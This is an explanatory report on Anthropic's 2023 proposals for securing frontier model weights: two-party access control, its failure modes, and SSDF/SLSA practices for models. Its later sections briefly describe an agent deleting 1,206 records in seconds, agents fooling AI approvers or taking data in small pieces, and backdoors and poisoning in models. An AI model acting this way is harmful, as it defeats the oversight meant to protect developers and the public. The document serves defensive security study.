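# Anthropic's 2023 frontier model security proposals and two-party access control

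## The July 2023 post and the risk it addressed

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. On 25 July 2023 it published *Frontier Model Security*, a post of about 1,000 words on how AI developers should protect frontier models, the most capable systems of the day, against theft and misuse. Its main idea is two-party control, which requires a second person to approve each request for sensitive access. Anthropic also made proposals on software standards and the role of government, and said that it was already putting the security measures into practice.

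### What a thief would take

Most of a large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the system produces useful output. In July 2023, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the process to a US Senate subcommittee as the training of circuits with billions or trillions of adjustable parameters, according to the official hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Once training is finished, a fairly generic program combines the weights with a user's text to compute a reply. A law firm's briefing from the same month, WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), defines weights more loosely as "the mathematical instructions that allow AI models to function", though they are numerical values that nobody can read as instructions.

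The expensive part of building a model is finding the right values for its weights. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the underlying methods, said at the Senate hearing that training a large model costs around a hundred million dollars. Anyone who copies the weights gets the result of that spending and needs only the program and suitable hardware to run the model.

A stolen copy of a model lacks a good part of the developer's safety work. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, described two kinds of safeguard against the misuse of Claude in biology. Anthropic had trained the model to be less likely to answer harmful requests, and it had also built separate systems to identify and disrupt users who break its rules. The separate systems watch traffic on the developer's own service, so they don't cover a stolen copy run elsewhere. The effects of the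 training are copied with the weights, but they may not last long. Bengio warned the senators that anyone with a pretrained model can tune it to a new task very cheaply, without the computing power that the original training took. He was talking about models that companies release on purpose, but his point also applies to stolen ones.

The developer also cannot take back a stolen copy. At the same hearing, Russell proposed compulsory recall for AI systems that break certain rules, and Amodei agreed that regulators would need a mechanism like this. A recall order can shut down a service, but it cannot remove a stolen file from a foreign intelligence agency's servers.

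A thief can get to the weights in several ways. An outsider has to break in, for example through an unpatched flaw in a server. A malicious employee already has access through the job, and the theft may look like ordinary work until the copy leaves the company. With a compromised account, an outsider gets hold of an honest employee's password or laptop and acts with that employee's permissions. Security specialists commonly group malicious employees and compromised accounts together as insider threats, because both involve the misuse of legitimate access. Requiring a second person's approval can help against both, whereas stronger defenses against break-ins don't stop a malicious employee and careful hiring doesn't prevent a compromised account. Anthropic mentioned insider risk and "the most advanced threat actors" as reasons large technology companies use the rule, and did not discuss compromised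 accounts.

### A leak, a pledge and a hearing

Model weights had already leaked publicly by the summer of 2023. Meta had released its LLaMA models in February, but only to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and the files spread quickly across the internet, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The largest of the four LLaMA models had 65 billion parameters, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, a common storage format, and so fit on a portable drive. Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, wrote that anyone could now download the model, tamper with it and deploy it for any purpose. Members of 4chan soon claimed to be running it on their own machines, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language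 Model Leaks Online*, whose reporter called the leak the first of a major technology firm's proprietary model.

Within days, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed the leak in his newsletter, which CyberScoop quoted. He wrote that nobody fully knows what such models can do, and that each additional copy in circulation makes it more likely that somebody will find a dangerous capability. He wrote that policy discussion was therefore moving towards controlling how models spread.

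However, the LLaMA leak is weaker evidence for Anthropic's later proposals than it looks. Meta had chosen to send the weights to researchers, so a copy could leak without anyone breaking into Meta or abusing an account there. An approval rule on Meta's own servers would have done little once researchers had the files. The damage also seemed modest at the time. Amodei told the senators in July that the risks from the open models released so far were "relatively limited", and that his concern was with where the technology was going. The leak did show that weights can't be recalled once they spread, but it provides much less evidence about how a determined thief would steal them from a company trying to protect them.

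American officials had raised that second problem. Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador for cyberspace, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal models from leading AI companies, according to *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser, said the government had already given the leading developers cybersecurity briefings.

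On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and the third of its eight commitments concerns weights. The companies promised to:

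- limit access to weights to people whose job function requires it;
- run a robust programme for detecting insider threats, consistent with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets; and
- store and work with the weights in "an appropriately secure environment".

Anthropic had made a real commitment, but it was narrow. It covered only the unreleased weights of models more powerful overall than any then on the market. The White House text lists Claude 2, which Anthropic had launched that month, among the models that set this threshold, so Anthropic's newest product fell outside the pledge. The terms were also loose. A company could satisfy the first item and still let any one of its authorised engineers copy the weights alone, with the detection programme as the only safeguard.

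Four days later, on 25 July, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard testimony from Amodei, Bengio and Russell on how to regulate AI. Its chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, wanted material for legislation. He welcomed the White House commitments as a start but called them "unspecific and unenforceable", according to the hearing record.

The first of three recommendations in Amodei's written testimony was that the United States should secure the AI supply chain, meaning chipmaking machines, chips, and the trained systems stored on the servers of companies like Anthropic. He wrote that trained systems are vulnerable to "export" through cybertheft or uncontrolled release. A country that keeps advanced chips from a rival can still lose the benefit if the rival copies the finished model. Amodei also wrote that frontier developers "should have to comply with stringent cybersecurity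 standards" in how they store their systems. He said Anthropic had shared its views on best practice with the US government and other labs, and was "moving to implement these practices ourselves".

Amodei expected that within two to three years AI systems might be able to supply the missing expertise for a large-scale biological attack, unless developers put guardrails in place. He conceded in his testimony that guardrails at responsible companies would not be enough, because a bad actor could build a model from scratch, repurpose an open one, or steal one from a company's servers. On this view, a developer's other safety measures depend on keeping its models secure.

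The post came up only in passing. When Senator Josh Hawley asked about restricting components made in China, Amodei replied that he worried more about American products ending up in the wrong places, and mentioned a blog post "out today" on the subject. He told the senators that a developer might spend millions and some day billions of dollars on a model, only for a state actor, a criminal or a "rogue organization" to steal it and use it irresponsibly.

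### From premise to request

Anthropic argued in the post that future advanced models could upend economic and national security affairs within and between states. Because the technology is strategic in this sense, Anthropic said, developers must secure it far beyond the standard practice for other commercial technologies. It said this protection must cover the models, their weights and the research behind them, and that governments and developers must be ready to provide it in the near term.

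The argument is weakest in moving from its first step, a forecast about future models, to its last, a request for action now. Anthropic cited no case of theft from an AI developer and did not estimate how likely one was. Amodei's testimony gives more support for acting early. He argued that policy should aim at where the technology would be in two to three years, given how fast it was moving. A company that waited for a dangerous model before rebuilding its access controls would presumably be late.

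A sceptic about the forecast could still accept a fair amount of this, since a file that costs a hundred million dollars to produce is worth protecting well on commercial grounds alone. The forecast is needed to support the further claim that ordinary commercial security falls short. Anthropic left the best reason for believing that claim unstated. If a model is stolen, the developer bears the loss of its investment, but other people would bear most of the harm, so a developer that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security. Anthropic came closest to this argument in its conclusion, where it admitted that it can be tempting to put security off when everything is going well, or when it seems to conflict with a company's other goals.

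From this argument Anthropic drew three proposals:

1. Developers should adopt two-party control, under which staff have no standing access to critical systems and must ask a coworker for access that expires.
2. Developers should build and deploy models under two existing sets of practices for secure software, the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) and Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), whose combination Anthropic called a "secure model development framework".
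3. AI developers should cooperate with government in the way that companies in critical-infrastructure sectors such as financial services do, perhaps as a special sub-sector of the existing IT sector.

Anthropic also said that many of the measures "can begin as voluntary arrangements", and that in time it may be appropriate for government to mandate them through procurement or regulation. Procurement rules could come early, making the measures a condition of government contracts for AI companies and cloud providers. Amodei took a firmer line in the Senate the same day. His phrase "should have to comply" implies a legal duty, and he mentioned no voluntary phase for security in his written testimony. But he also left the standards unspecified there, and did not mention two-party control, SSDF or SLSA.

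Anthropic wrote in the post that developers should apply two-party control to "all systems involved in the development, training, hosting, and deployment of frontier AI models". Besides the weights, this covers the machines on which researchers train a model, the training code and the servers that handle customer requests. Unlike the White House commitment, it makes no exception for models already on the market. The broad scope makes sense because someone who controls the training code or the servers may be able to tamper with a model or reach the weights indirectly. Two bullet points later, however, Anthropic described the design as one in which nobody has persistent access to "production-critical environments". It defined neither phrase, and the second could cover much less than all systems.

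Anthropic also said in the post that it was adopting these practices itself. It called the recommendations practices that it "is in the process of implementing", and later wrote that it "is implementing two-party controls, SSDF, SLSA, and other cybersecurity best practices". Amodei's phrase "moving to implement" means much the same. None of these statements includes a start date, a deadline, a list of the systems already covered or the name of an outside auditor. An outsider in July 2023 could not tell whether two-party control already protected every cluster at Anthropic or was still a plan for the first one. Anthropic reported work in progress but did not commit in the post to finishing it, and the security commitments of its Responsible Scaling Policy were still two months away.

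## Two-party control over access to model weights

Anthropic described almost the whole design in one sentence of its post. It ruled out persistent access, meaning permission to enter a system at any time without a new request, and said each request to a coworker must give a business reason. Anthropic described no further procedure and named none of the technology companies that already used the pattern. Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services*, from June 2024, describes Google's own version in detail and supplies most of the missing steps, although Google is describing its own practices.

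### One request from start to finish

An engineer at an AI developer may need to find out why a server that holds model weights keeps crashing. If she has persistent access, she can just log in. She can also log in at midnight on a holiday for no reason, and so can anyone who has stolen her password.

Under two-party control, an employee's account can request access to model weights but has no access until a second person approves. Google calls such an employee an eligible member of a role, where a role is an identity with power over particular production data. A thief who steals the employee's password when no approval is in effect can only request access.

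The person seeking access files a request that names the server, the time needed and the reason. A free-text reason is of little use because the requester can type anything. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and other Google engineers, recommends a structured justification, such as a bug or ticket number. Software can then check that the ticket exists and concerns this server. For sufficiently sensitive services, Google wants the request to refer to an ongoing production emergency.

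The request then goes to a coworker with the authority to judge it. He can check whether the server is crashing, whether she would normally be the one to fix it, and whether four hours is reasonable. If he approves, the system temporarily adds her to the role. Google's grants typically last less than a day.

While the grant is active, the system logs who asked, who approved, the reason and what she does. The log is much better evidence if she runs specific commands than if she opens a general-purpose session. Barrett and colleagues point out that a record of someone opening such a session shows very little about what they did in it, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many tools that record these sessions. For the most critical services at Google, a security team also checks every grant afterwards.

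When the four hours are up, the software automatically removes her from the role. This matters because people tend to keep permissions after the task that justified them is over. If the server is still crashing, she has to request access again.

Google tries to make even these grants rare. Most of its staff work through safe proxies, programs that run a fixed set of commands on an employee's behalf. A harmless command, such as listing how much memory a machine is using, can run at once, while a command that deletes files may need a second person's approval. That approval covers one visible action instead of several unsupervised hours. Barrett and colleagues prefer this where possible because the approver knows much more precisely what he is authorising. This makes a large difference for model weights, because someone given four hours on the server may be able to copy them, which approval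 to restart one program wouldn't allow.

### Approving access, reviewing code and acting together

In the example, the coworker approves the request and goes back to his own work. The engineer then works alone on the server until the grant expires. If she lied about the reason, his approval doesn't prevent her from copying the weights, but it does leave a record with both their names, which may deter her.

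In code review, by contrast, the second person examines a particular change before it goes into use. Google lists the two separately in its guidance on review, along with checks on configuration changes. A developer needs both to protect weights, since the programs that answer customers' questions read the weights all day. Anyone who could change one of those programs without a second person's review could make it send the weights elsewhere, without requesting access to the server. Google's defence is a system that checks that software comes from peer-reviewed code before it runs. According to Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, the aim is to prevent an employee acting alone from reaching user data, directly or indirectly.

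In nuclear security, two people must take part in the act itself. Wellerstein (2018) notes in *Two-man rule* that the crew of a Titan II, an American Cold War missile, had to turn two keys at the same time, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both. The U.S. Air Force (2024) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation involving a nuclear weapon, with a few stated exceptions. Both must know the relevant safety and security rules and be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. The coworker in Anthropic's scheme has no comparable duty, at least on paper, and doesn't have to watch.

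The terminology blurs these differences. The US standards institute NIST treats "dual authorization" and "two-person control" as the same thing in its catalogue of security measures, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Two authorised people must approve a command or other action before it goes ahead, and each organisation chooses which actions to cover. A company could apply the rule to logging in or only to copying the weights, and would describe either as two-person control.

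The research institute RAND was more specific in its 2024 report on protecting model weights. It set out five security levels, graded by the strongest attacker each should stop. At the third level, nobody has persistent access, and at least two people approve every update to sensitive code. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each full copy of the weights. RAND would also let no more than 20 people make copies. Most authorised users would work through software that restricts what comes out, so they could never read the weights directly.

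### The precedents in the post

Anthropic supported its proposal by listing other fields that use two-party control. The list began with vaults that need two people with two keys, followed by "multi-party review patterns" in manufacturing, food, medical devices and finance. "Review" is the accurate term for most of these examples.

A bank vault uses a true two-person rule, which the FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls*, a manual for US bank examiners, calls joint custody. Different people hold the two keys, or the two halves of a combination, and share responsibility for the contents. If each guards their part carefully, only collusion can defeat the arrangement.

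The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX) makes managers of listed American companies assess their controls over financial reporting. It does not require two-party control. Companies commonly meet it through segregation of duties, which the FDIC manual treats separately from joint custody. One employee's work serves as a check on another's, so a loan officer who makes a loan shouldn't also pay out the money or accept the repayments. Some of these checks block an action in advance, such as an automatic hold on a dormant account, which the FDIC says a teller can lift only with a second person's approval. This hold resembles Anthropic's design more closely than the vault does, but it is one of many controls that companies use.

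Good manufacturing practice (GMP) also only partly matches two-party control. American rules for medicines require a second person to verify each ingredient that a worker adds to a batch by hand, which comes close to a two-person rule. They also give a quality unit the power to reject the finished batch, which is review rather than two-party control. Other items on Anthropic's list are further from two-party control. For example, the "PCQI" in its food example is one trained person who oversees a factory's food safety plan.

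Review after the event works in drug manufacturing because the company can destroy a bad batch before anyone takes the medicine. It works much less well for model weights. A reviewer who discovers a theft the next morning can help identify the thief and fix the security weakness, but nobody can recall the stolen copy. The precedents show that organisations can tolerate requiring a second person, but not that an approval system stops a determined thief. The vault comes closest to stopping one, and it requires both people to be present when the door opens.

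### A worked example with assumed numbers

Simple arithmetic shows what the rule could achieve and what the result depends on. All the numbers are assumptions, and the calculation treats the events as independent.

Suppose 100 people have persistent access to the weights, and an attacker has a 1% chance per year of compromising each account. The chance that all 100 accounts stay safe for a year is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one is compromised is about 63%.

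Now suppose that an attacker with a compromised account must request access, and that coworkers approve a false request 5% of the time. Each account then leads to an exposure with probability 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005, and the yearly chance across all 100 accounts falls to 4.9%. If the attacker can ask five times, the chance that at least one request succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and the yearly risk rises to about 20%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on what happens after a refusal. The attacker can try someone else if the coworker only clicks "no", but probably gets just one attempt if the coworker phones the engineer to ask about the request.

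| Assumed situation | Chance of at least one exposure in a year |
|---|---|
| 100 people with persistent access | 63% |
| Approval required, one false request per compromised account | 4.9% |
| Approval required, five false requests per compromised account | about 20% |
| One false request, plus a 5% chance that an attacker controls every workstation | 9.6% |

The rule also reduces how long each account can access the weights. If 100 people have persistent access, each has it for 8,760 hours a year, or 876,000 person-hours in total. If each instead receives twenty four-hour grants a year, the total is 8,000 person-hours, less than 1% as much. A stolen password tried at a random moment would therefore almost certainly not give access to the weights.

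This offers less protection against a patient attacker. Twenty evenly spaced grants a year are about 18 days apart. Malicious software that stays on the engineer's laptop for 18 days will be there when she receives a genuine grant, and it can act during her session without requesting approval. The 4.9% figure does not account for this attacker. Stopping the attacker requires finding the intrusion within days or limiting what anyone can do during a session, as Google's safe proxies do.

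The assumption of independence is also optimistic. Barrett and colleagues note that in a large organisation the requester and the approver usually work on the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into all of them, then file the request from one machine and approve it from another. Adding a 5% yearly chance of this to the example roughly doubles the risk under two-party control, from 4.9% to 9.6%, but raises the risk under persistent access only from 63% to 65%. The second person gives no protection against shared failures, so these matter most to an organisation that has already dealt with the separate ones.

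Google's engineers also suggest requiring the requester to confirm a sensitive action on a hardened phone, so that an attacker needs more than control of the workstations. This doesn't stop a dishonest employee, who can confirm her own request, and Barrett and colleagues recommend combining it with a second person's approval.

### Where the rule gives way

Two-party control can fail if the two people collude. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* gives the usual reasoning that two people are much less likely to agree on wrongdoing than one person is to attempt it alone. That seems right for ordinary fraud, but less so for a foreign intelligence service, which could try to recruit or threaten a second employee, though each approach takes more effort and adds another chance of discovery. NIST suggests rotating the people who give approval. For banks, the FDIC also recommends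 that every employee be away from their duties for two consecutive weeks a year, since embezzlers usually have to be present to keep a fraud hidden. Much of this protection disappears if the engineer can choose her own approver, and Anthropic did not say who chooses the coworker.

Honest approvers may also stop paying attention. In the worked example, 100 people with twenty grants each make 2,000 genuine requests a year. At a 1% compromise rate, the company should expect about one compromised account, and so perhaps one false request among the 2,000. The assumed 5% miss rate may well be too optimistic for approvers who have other work to do and hardly ever see a false request. A company could measure its own rate by sending fake requests, as many already do with phishing emails. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may also feel unable to refuse a manager, or someone standing over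 their desk, and that an approval system is of little value unless people can say no. They propose letting approvers refer a doubtful request to a security team afterwards, or having an independent person audit a share of all approvals.

Emergencies create pressure to skip the second person. The usual solution, which security engineers call "breakglass" access, bypasses the normal authorisation system. Google Cloud requires a second person even for emergency access to its most critical services, except when the company has locked itself out. It keeps the keys for that case offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records everything that anyone does with them. According to The President and the Bomb, the 2013 version of *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* allowed violations of the nuclear two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatened the safety of people or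 the security of a weapon, but did not count war plan exercises as emergencies. A narrow definition like this is important because breakglass access that people use every week is a form of persistent access. Experts told RAND that legal and operations staff sometimes hold emergency access to highly sensitive material, and that some of these departments are easier to attack than the engineers are.

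An administrator of the approval system who can edit the list of approvers, lengthen a grant or switch off the log doesn't need a coworker's consent. The obvious remedy is to put changes to the approval system under two-party control as well, and RAND stresses that nobody should be able to force through a change to security-relevant code. An outside attacker may also target the approval system. RAND notes that the intruders in the SolarWinds breach forged the tokens that Microsoft's cloud accepted as proof of identity. Anyone who can forge the proof of identity that an approval system accepts can appear to be both the requester and the approver.

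Anthropic's rule is that no person should have persistent access to the weights, but the automated accounts used to train a model or serve it to customers have to read the weights continuously, so they can't depend on a coworker's approval every four hours. Protecting these accounts means controlling the code they run, which again requires code review. Google acknowledges that its own code-approval system can slow down experiments and early development, so some workloads always run without it, such as experiments on data that isn't sensitive. AI researchers can't always make that exception, because many of their experiments use the weights themselves.

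Finally, an attacker may avoid the approved route, for example by exploiting a software flaw in the server or getting physical access to it, so that nobody receives a request they could refuse. Anthropic acknowledged in the post that two-party control depends on a full range of other security practices. RAND's third level includes two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if the other fails completely.

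### Whether a small lab can afford it

Anthropic claimed that "even emerging AI labs, without large enterprise resources" can implement these controls. It offered no costs and no example.

Some evidence supports the claim. Monzo (2023), a British bank far smaller than Google, described a system in which two engineers can together raise their privileges temporarily to fix an urgent problem. Simple versions are also available off the shelf. IT Brew's *Google offers multi-party approval option for vault-like admin actions* (2024) reports that in April 2024 Google announced an approval feature for Workspace, its office software, for customers with more than one senior administrator. The feature covers sensitive administrative actions such as turning off multi-factor login, so it wouldn't protect weights directly, but it shows that a company no longer has to build everything itself.

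Reviewing requests doesn't take long either. If each of the 2,000 requests in the worked example takes a coworker ten minutes, the total is 333 hours a year, or about nine working weeks spread over 100 people. A lab in which ten people have access would need about 33 hours. Keeping a second person available is a larger burden. In a team of four engineers with one on call at night, each is on duty one week in four, but this rises to every other week if two must be awake to approve each other's access.

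A small team also has fewer people who can judge a request independently. The approver may be the requester's closest colleague or her boss, and one of the two may also administer the approval system. For agencies too small to separate roles, Missouri's guidance recommends compensating with measures such as more auditing, which is sensible but leaves those agencies without two-party control.

*Google Cloud IAM Designs for Self-Service Privilege Escalation*, from the security consultancy Praetorian, notes that early-stage products often have few resources for security, and that adding controls to a finished system is difficult and gets in developers' way. A new lab with a handful of servers may therefore find it easier to adopt two-party control than a large lab with years of old habits. Research tools could still be an obstacle, because according to RAND, popular software for debugging models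 and studying how they work requires full access to the weights, which RAND's third security level would not allow.

At RAND's lowest security level, the security team may be a single person. The third level, which calls for approval by several people and an end to persistent access, also calls for at least two dozen security staff, or 5% of all employees if that is more. Those staff are for the whole level, not just the approval rule. But Anthropic itself said that the rule depends on other good practices, so a lab that adopts it without them gets only part of the protection.

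A large budget and strong motivation don't guarantee success either, as the US National Security Agency found. Its director introduced two-person access after the contractor Edward Snowden leaked large amounts of the agency's data in 2013. In a 2016 audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the agency had at least partly implemented two-person access to data centres and machine rooms, but had no guidance on managing keys. The agency had also not effectively reduced the number of users with special privileges, according to Government Executive (2017). In 2018, five years after the leak, the agency's own inspector general reported that it had not properly implemented two-person access in its data centres and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018).

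Anthropic's claim is believable for a few important systems, such as the servers that store finished weights, but much harder to believe for all the systems Anthropic wanted the rule to cover.

### AI agents as coworkers

In 2023 Anthropic could assume that a coworker was a person. Companies now also give credentials to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* argues that ordinary access systems assume either a human user or a fixed program with a predictable job, and that agents are neither. The two usual safeguards therefore fit agents badly, because coworker approval suits people who make a few requests a week and code review suits programs that do the same thing every time.

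Speed is the most obvious difficulty. Okta's *AI Agents in the Enterprise* (2026) warns that agents work too fast for human approval and that users end up approving things they don't fully understand. It cites an agent from the software company Replit that deleted 1,206 records in seconds, and mentions a rate of 5,000 operations a minute. A person who spent ten seconds on each operation could review six a minute. Time limits also offer much less protection, because at 5,000 operations a minute an agent with a four-hour grant could carry out 1.2 million. Okta, which sells identity software, and its subsidiary Auth0 both have a commercial interest in stressing the problem, though that doesn't change these calculations.

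Okta still recommends requiring human approval before an agent releases software into production, and issuing credentials only when the agent needs them. This can work if people approve a small number of consequential actions and fixed rules govern the rest. Those rules would have to limit how much data an agent can take as well as how long it has access, since it can take a large file in small pieces. The NHI Management Group, an industry group concerned with machine identities, warns that requests for data may each look safe but be dangerous together, and that reviewers who see many similar requests begin to approve them by pattern.

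Delegation to an agent makes it harder to identify the two parties. If an engineer starts an agent that requests access to the weights, and she approves the request, the log shows two identities but only one person made a decision. An attacker who controls her laptop controls both identities. The NHI Management Group suggests asking which entity will actually use the access, for how long and under what policy, and says there is no universal standard yet. A stricter rule would require approval from a person other than the one running the agent, and the log would name the agent, the person responsible for it and the approver.

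A company might also have an AI system approve requests. It would be available at night, review the two-thousandth request as carefully as the first, and have no reason to defer to a manager. But if the requester is an agent built on the same model, text that deceives one may well deceive the other, a shared weakness like that of identical workstations. In the worked example, this could raise the approval rate for false requests from 5% to nearly 100%. An AI reviewer is safer as an additional check before a human decides, able to refuse requests but not approve them.

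## Secure development practices applied to models

Anthropic's second proposal includes code review, which two-party control depends on. Anthropic wanted developers to apply two standards to models, SSDF and SLSA, which it called the "gold-standard" for secure development. SSDF is a broad set of practices for any organisation that makes software. SLSA is narrower and grades how well a developer can prove where a particular file came from.

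### The two standards

In NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework*, the agency sorts the practices into four groups:

- **Prepare the Organization:** set security requirements, assign responsibilities, train staff and choose tools.
- **Protect the Software:** guard code against tampering and unauthorised access, and give customers a way to check that a release is genuine.
- **Produce Well-Secured Software:** design, write, review and test software so that releases contain few vulnerabilities.
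- **Respond to Vulnerabilities:** find the flaws that remain after release, fix them and deal with their causes.

NIST describes outcomes and leaves the methods to the developer. One task, for example, is to store code so that only authorised people and tools can access it. A developer could do this with two-party control or with a much looser list of permitted users. NIST also says SSDF is not a checklist and that developers should weigh risk, cost and feasibility when choosing practices. A company that says it follows SSDF therefore tells outsiders fairly little unless it also says which practices it chose and how it carries them out.

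SLSA is easier to test. A developer must produce provenance, a record of who built a file, by what process and from which inputs. From level 2 upwards the provenance carries a digital signature, which a computer calculates with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that record. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels:

| Build level | What the developer needs | What it protects against |
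|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Provenance, which may be incomplete or unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| 2 | Provenance that a hosted build platform generates and signs | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened platform that isolates builds from each other and from the signing key | Tampering during the build, including by insiders |

A build platform is a central service that turns source code into a finished program. At level 2, a dishonest engineer might still write build instructions that steal the platform's signing key and use it to forge provenance for another file. Level 3 requires the platform to prevent build instructions from accessing the key.

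Anthropic did not say which SLSA level it was aiming for. A company at level 1 could truthfully claim to be implementing SLSA, although the specification describes level 1 provenance as trivial to forge. SLSA 1.0, the version current in July 2023, covered only the build because its editors had removed the earlier requirements for source code. They restored this coverage in version 1.2 as a separate Source Track. Under that track, the owner of the code decides what process a change must go through, and customers can check the records for a particular version of the code against their own standards.

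### One model from code to deployment

Suppose a developer uses the two standards together, as it could when training a model. Its engineers write a training program, and a second engineer reviews each change. A build platform turns the reviewed code into the program that will run on the training cluster, and signs its provenance. According to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), SLSA provenance identifies the finished file, the builder, the build definition, the parameters and the dependencies (the outside components the program uses). The cluster checks the provenance before it starts the program, and refuses to run anything built from unreviewed code.

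Another team collects the training data. For each dataset, it records the source and the filtering steps, and checks for poisoning, which is material planted to change the model's behaviour. It also computes a hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents that changes if even one character does. The cluster recomputes the hash just before training. If the two hashes match, the cluster is using the data the team approved, though the team may still have missed something harmful in it.

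Training takes weeks, so the cluster regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, to avoid losing the whole run in a crash. An insider can sabotage the model by altering a checkpoint. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, mentioned on its podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that interns had done this to other interns' work. The training job restarted from the altered checkpoint and produced a less accurate model. In the example, the cluster hashes each checkpoint when saving it and checks the hash before resuming. It also logs the settings, the software versions and every restart.

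After training and testing, the developer chooses one checkpoint for release. A signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list. Maruseac recommends computing the hashes during training or immediately afterwards. During any delay, someone could replace a file unnoticed.

Finally, each server that handles customer requests recomputes the hashes and checks the signature before it loads the weights. If an intruder has swapped in an altered model, the server does not run it. Developers often convert a model to a smaller format before deployment. The converted files no longer match the original signature, so the developer has to record the conversion and sign the result as well.

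### How far a model resembles software

Anthropic wrote that producing and deploying a model is "almost identical to building software and then deploying it". This is accurate for much of the example, since the training program, data-processing scripts and server programs are all ordinary software. A finished model is a set of files, which a developer can store, hash and sign like any others. Maruseac said that the OpenSSF signing tool treats a model as a collection of files, so the same code can sign datasets with almost no changes.

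The comparison is weaker for training data. Programmers write the source code that determines what a program does, and their colleagues can read it, but a model's behaviour comes largely from a dataset far too large for anyone to read in full. NIST's extension of SSDF to AI, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges that developers don't always know where their data came from and recommends recording which data have no known origin.

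Training runs are also hard to repeat exactly. With ordinary software, an outsider can check a provenance record by rebuilding the program and comparing the files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a free operating system, pass this test. Rounding makes the same check difficult for training. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Thousands of chips that add numbers in a slightly different order each time can therefore produce different weights from the same code and data, and every later step of training builds on the difference.

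Engineers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training. An outsider checking the result would still have to pay for the whole training run again, which Bengio estimated in 2023 at around $100 million, while rebuilding a Debian package costs almost nothing by comparison.

Liu and Tsai tested a much simpler step, quantization, which shrinks a finished model by storing its weights less precisely. They took the 200 most downloaded collections of GGUF models from the sharing site Hugging Face. GGUF is a popular format for running models on personal computers. None of the 198 collections they could assess recorded enough for an outsider to recreate the file from the record alone, in large part because the format has no field for the build environment.

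Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four of these collections. They had to supply a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the missing numerical precision for storing each part. With these, seven of the eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor and five on another. Better records would solve much of the problem for quantization. Training is likely to be harder to reproduce because it involves a very long series of interdependent steps, whereas quantization converts finished weights.

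Engineers cannot review weights the way they review code. A reviewer may notice a line in a twenty-line code change that sends data to an outside address, but comparing two versions of a model with 65 billion parameters shows only billions of changed numbers. Maruseac said that looking at the weights cannot show whether a model is malicious, and that people find out only when they run it. Even then, testers see responses only to the inputs they try, so they could easily miss a backdoor that a secret phrase activates. Booth and colleagues recommend scanning all models for backdoors but warn that some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly. The second person therefore has to review the code, data and settings that produce the weights.

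A programmer can often fix a flaw in ordinary software by changing a few lines and rebuilding the program in minutes, but fixing a flaw in a model's weights may require more training or a new run from scratch. Booth and colleagues advise developers to plan for this extra work and to decide in advance when they would return to an earlier version.

### NIST's extension of SSDF

In its post of 25 July 2023, Anthropic encouraged extending SSDF to model development within NIST's standard-setting process. That October, President Biden instructed NIST in Executive Order 14110 to do something very similar for generative AI and "dual-use foundation models" (powerful general models that could pose serious risks to security). NIST held a workshop in January 2024, and Booth and colleagues published a draft in April. NIST released the final version, SP 800-218A, on 26 July 2024.

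The timing does not show that NIST acted on Anthropic's request. Booth and colleagues credit the executive order, the workshop and public comments, and they name no company. Anthropic may have argued for the idea elsewhere, but it was a fairly natural one for anyone who already knew SSDF. For example, *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models, reports that Google's Model Transparency initiative proposed applying SLSA and existing signing tools to machine learning.

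The biggest addition is a practice for training data. Developers should analyse data for poisoning and tampering before using it, track its origin where they can, and include adversarial examples in training and testing. Booth and colleagues also added tasks for protecting training data and weights from unauthorised access and for continuously monitoring development systems. They mention SLSA as one way to share provenance records, which connects the two standards Anthropic had paired.

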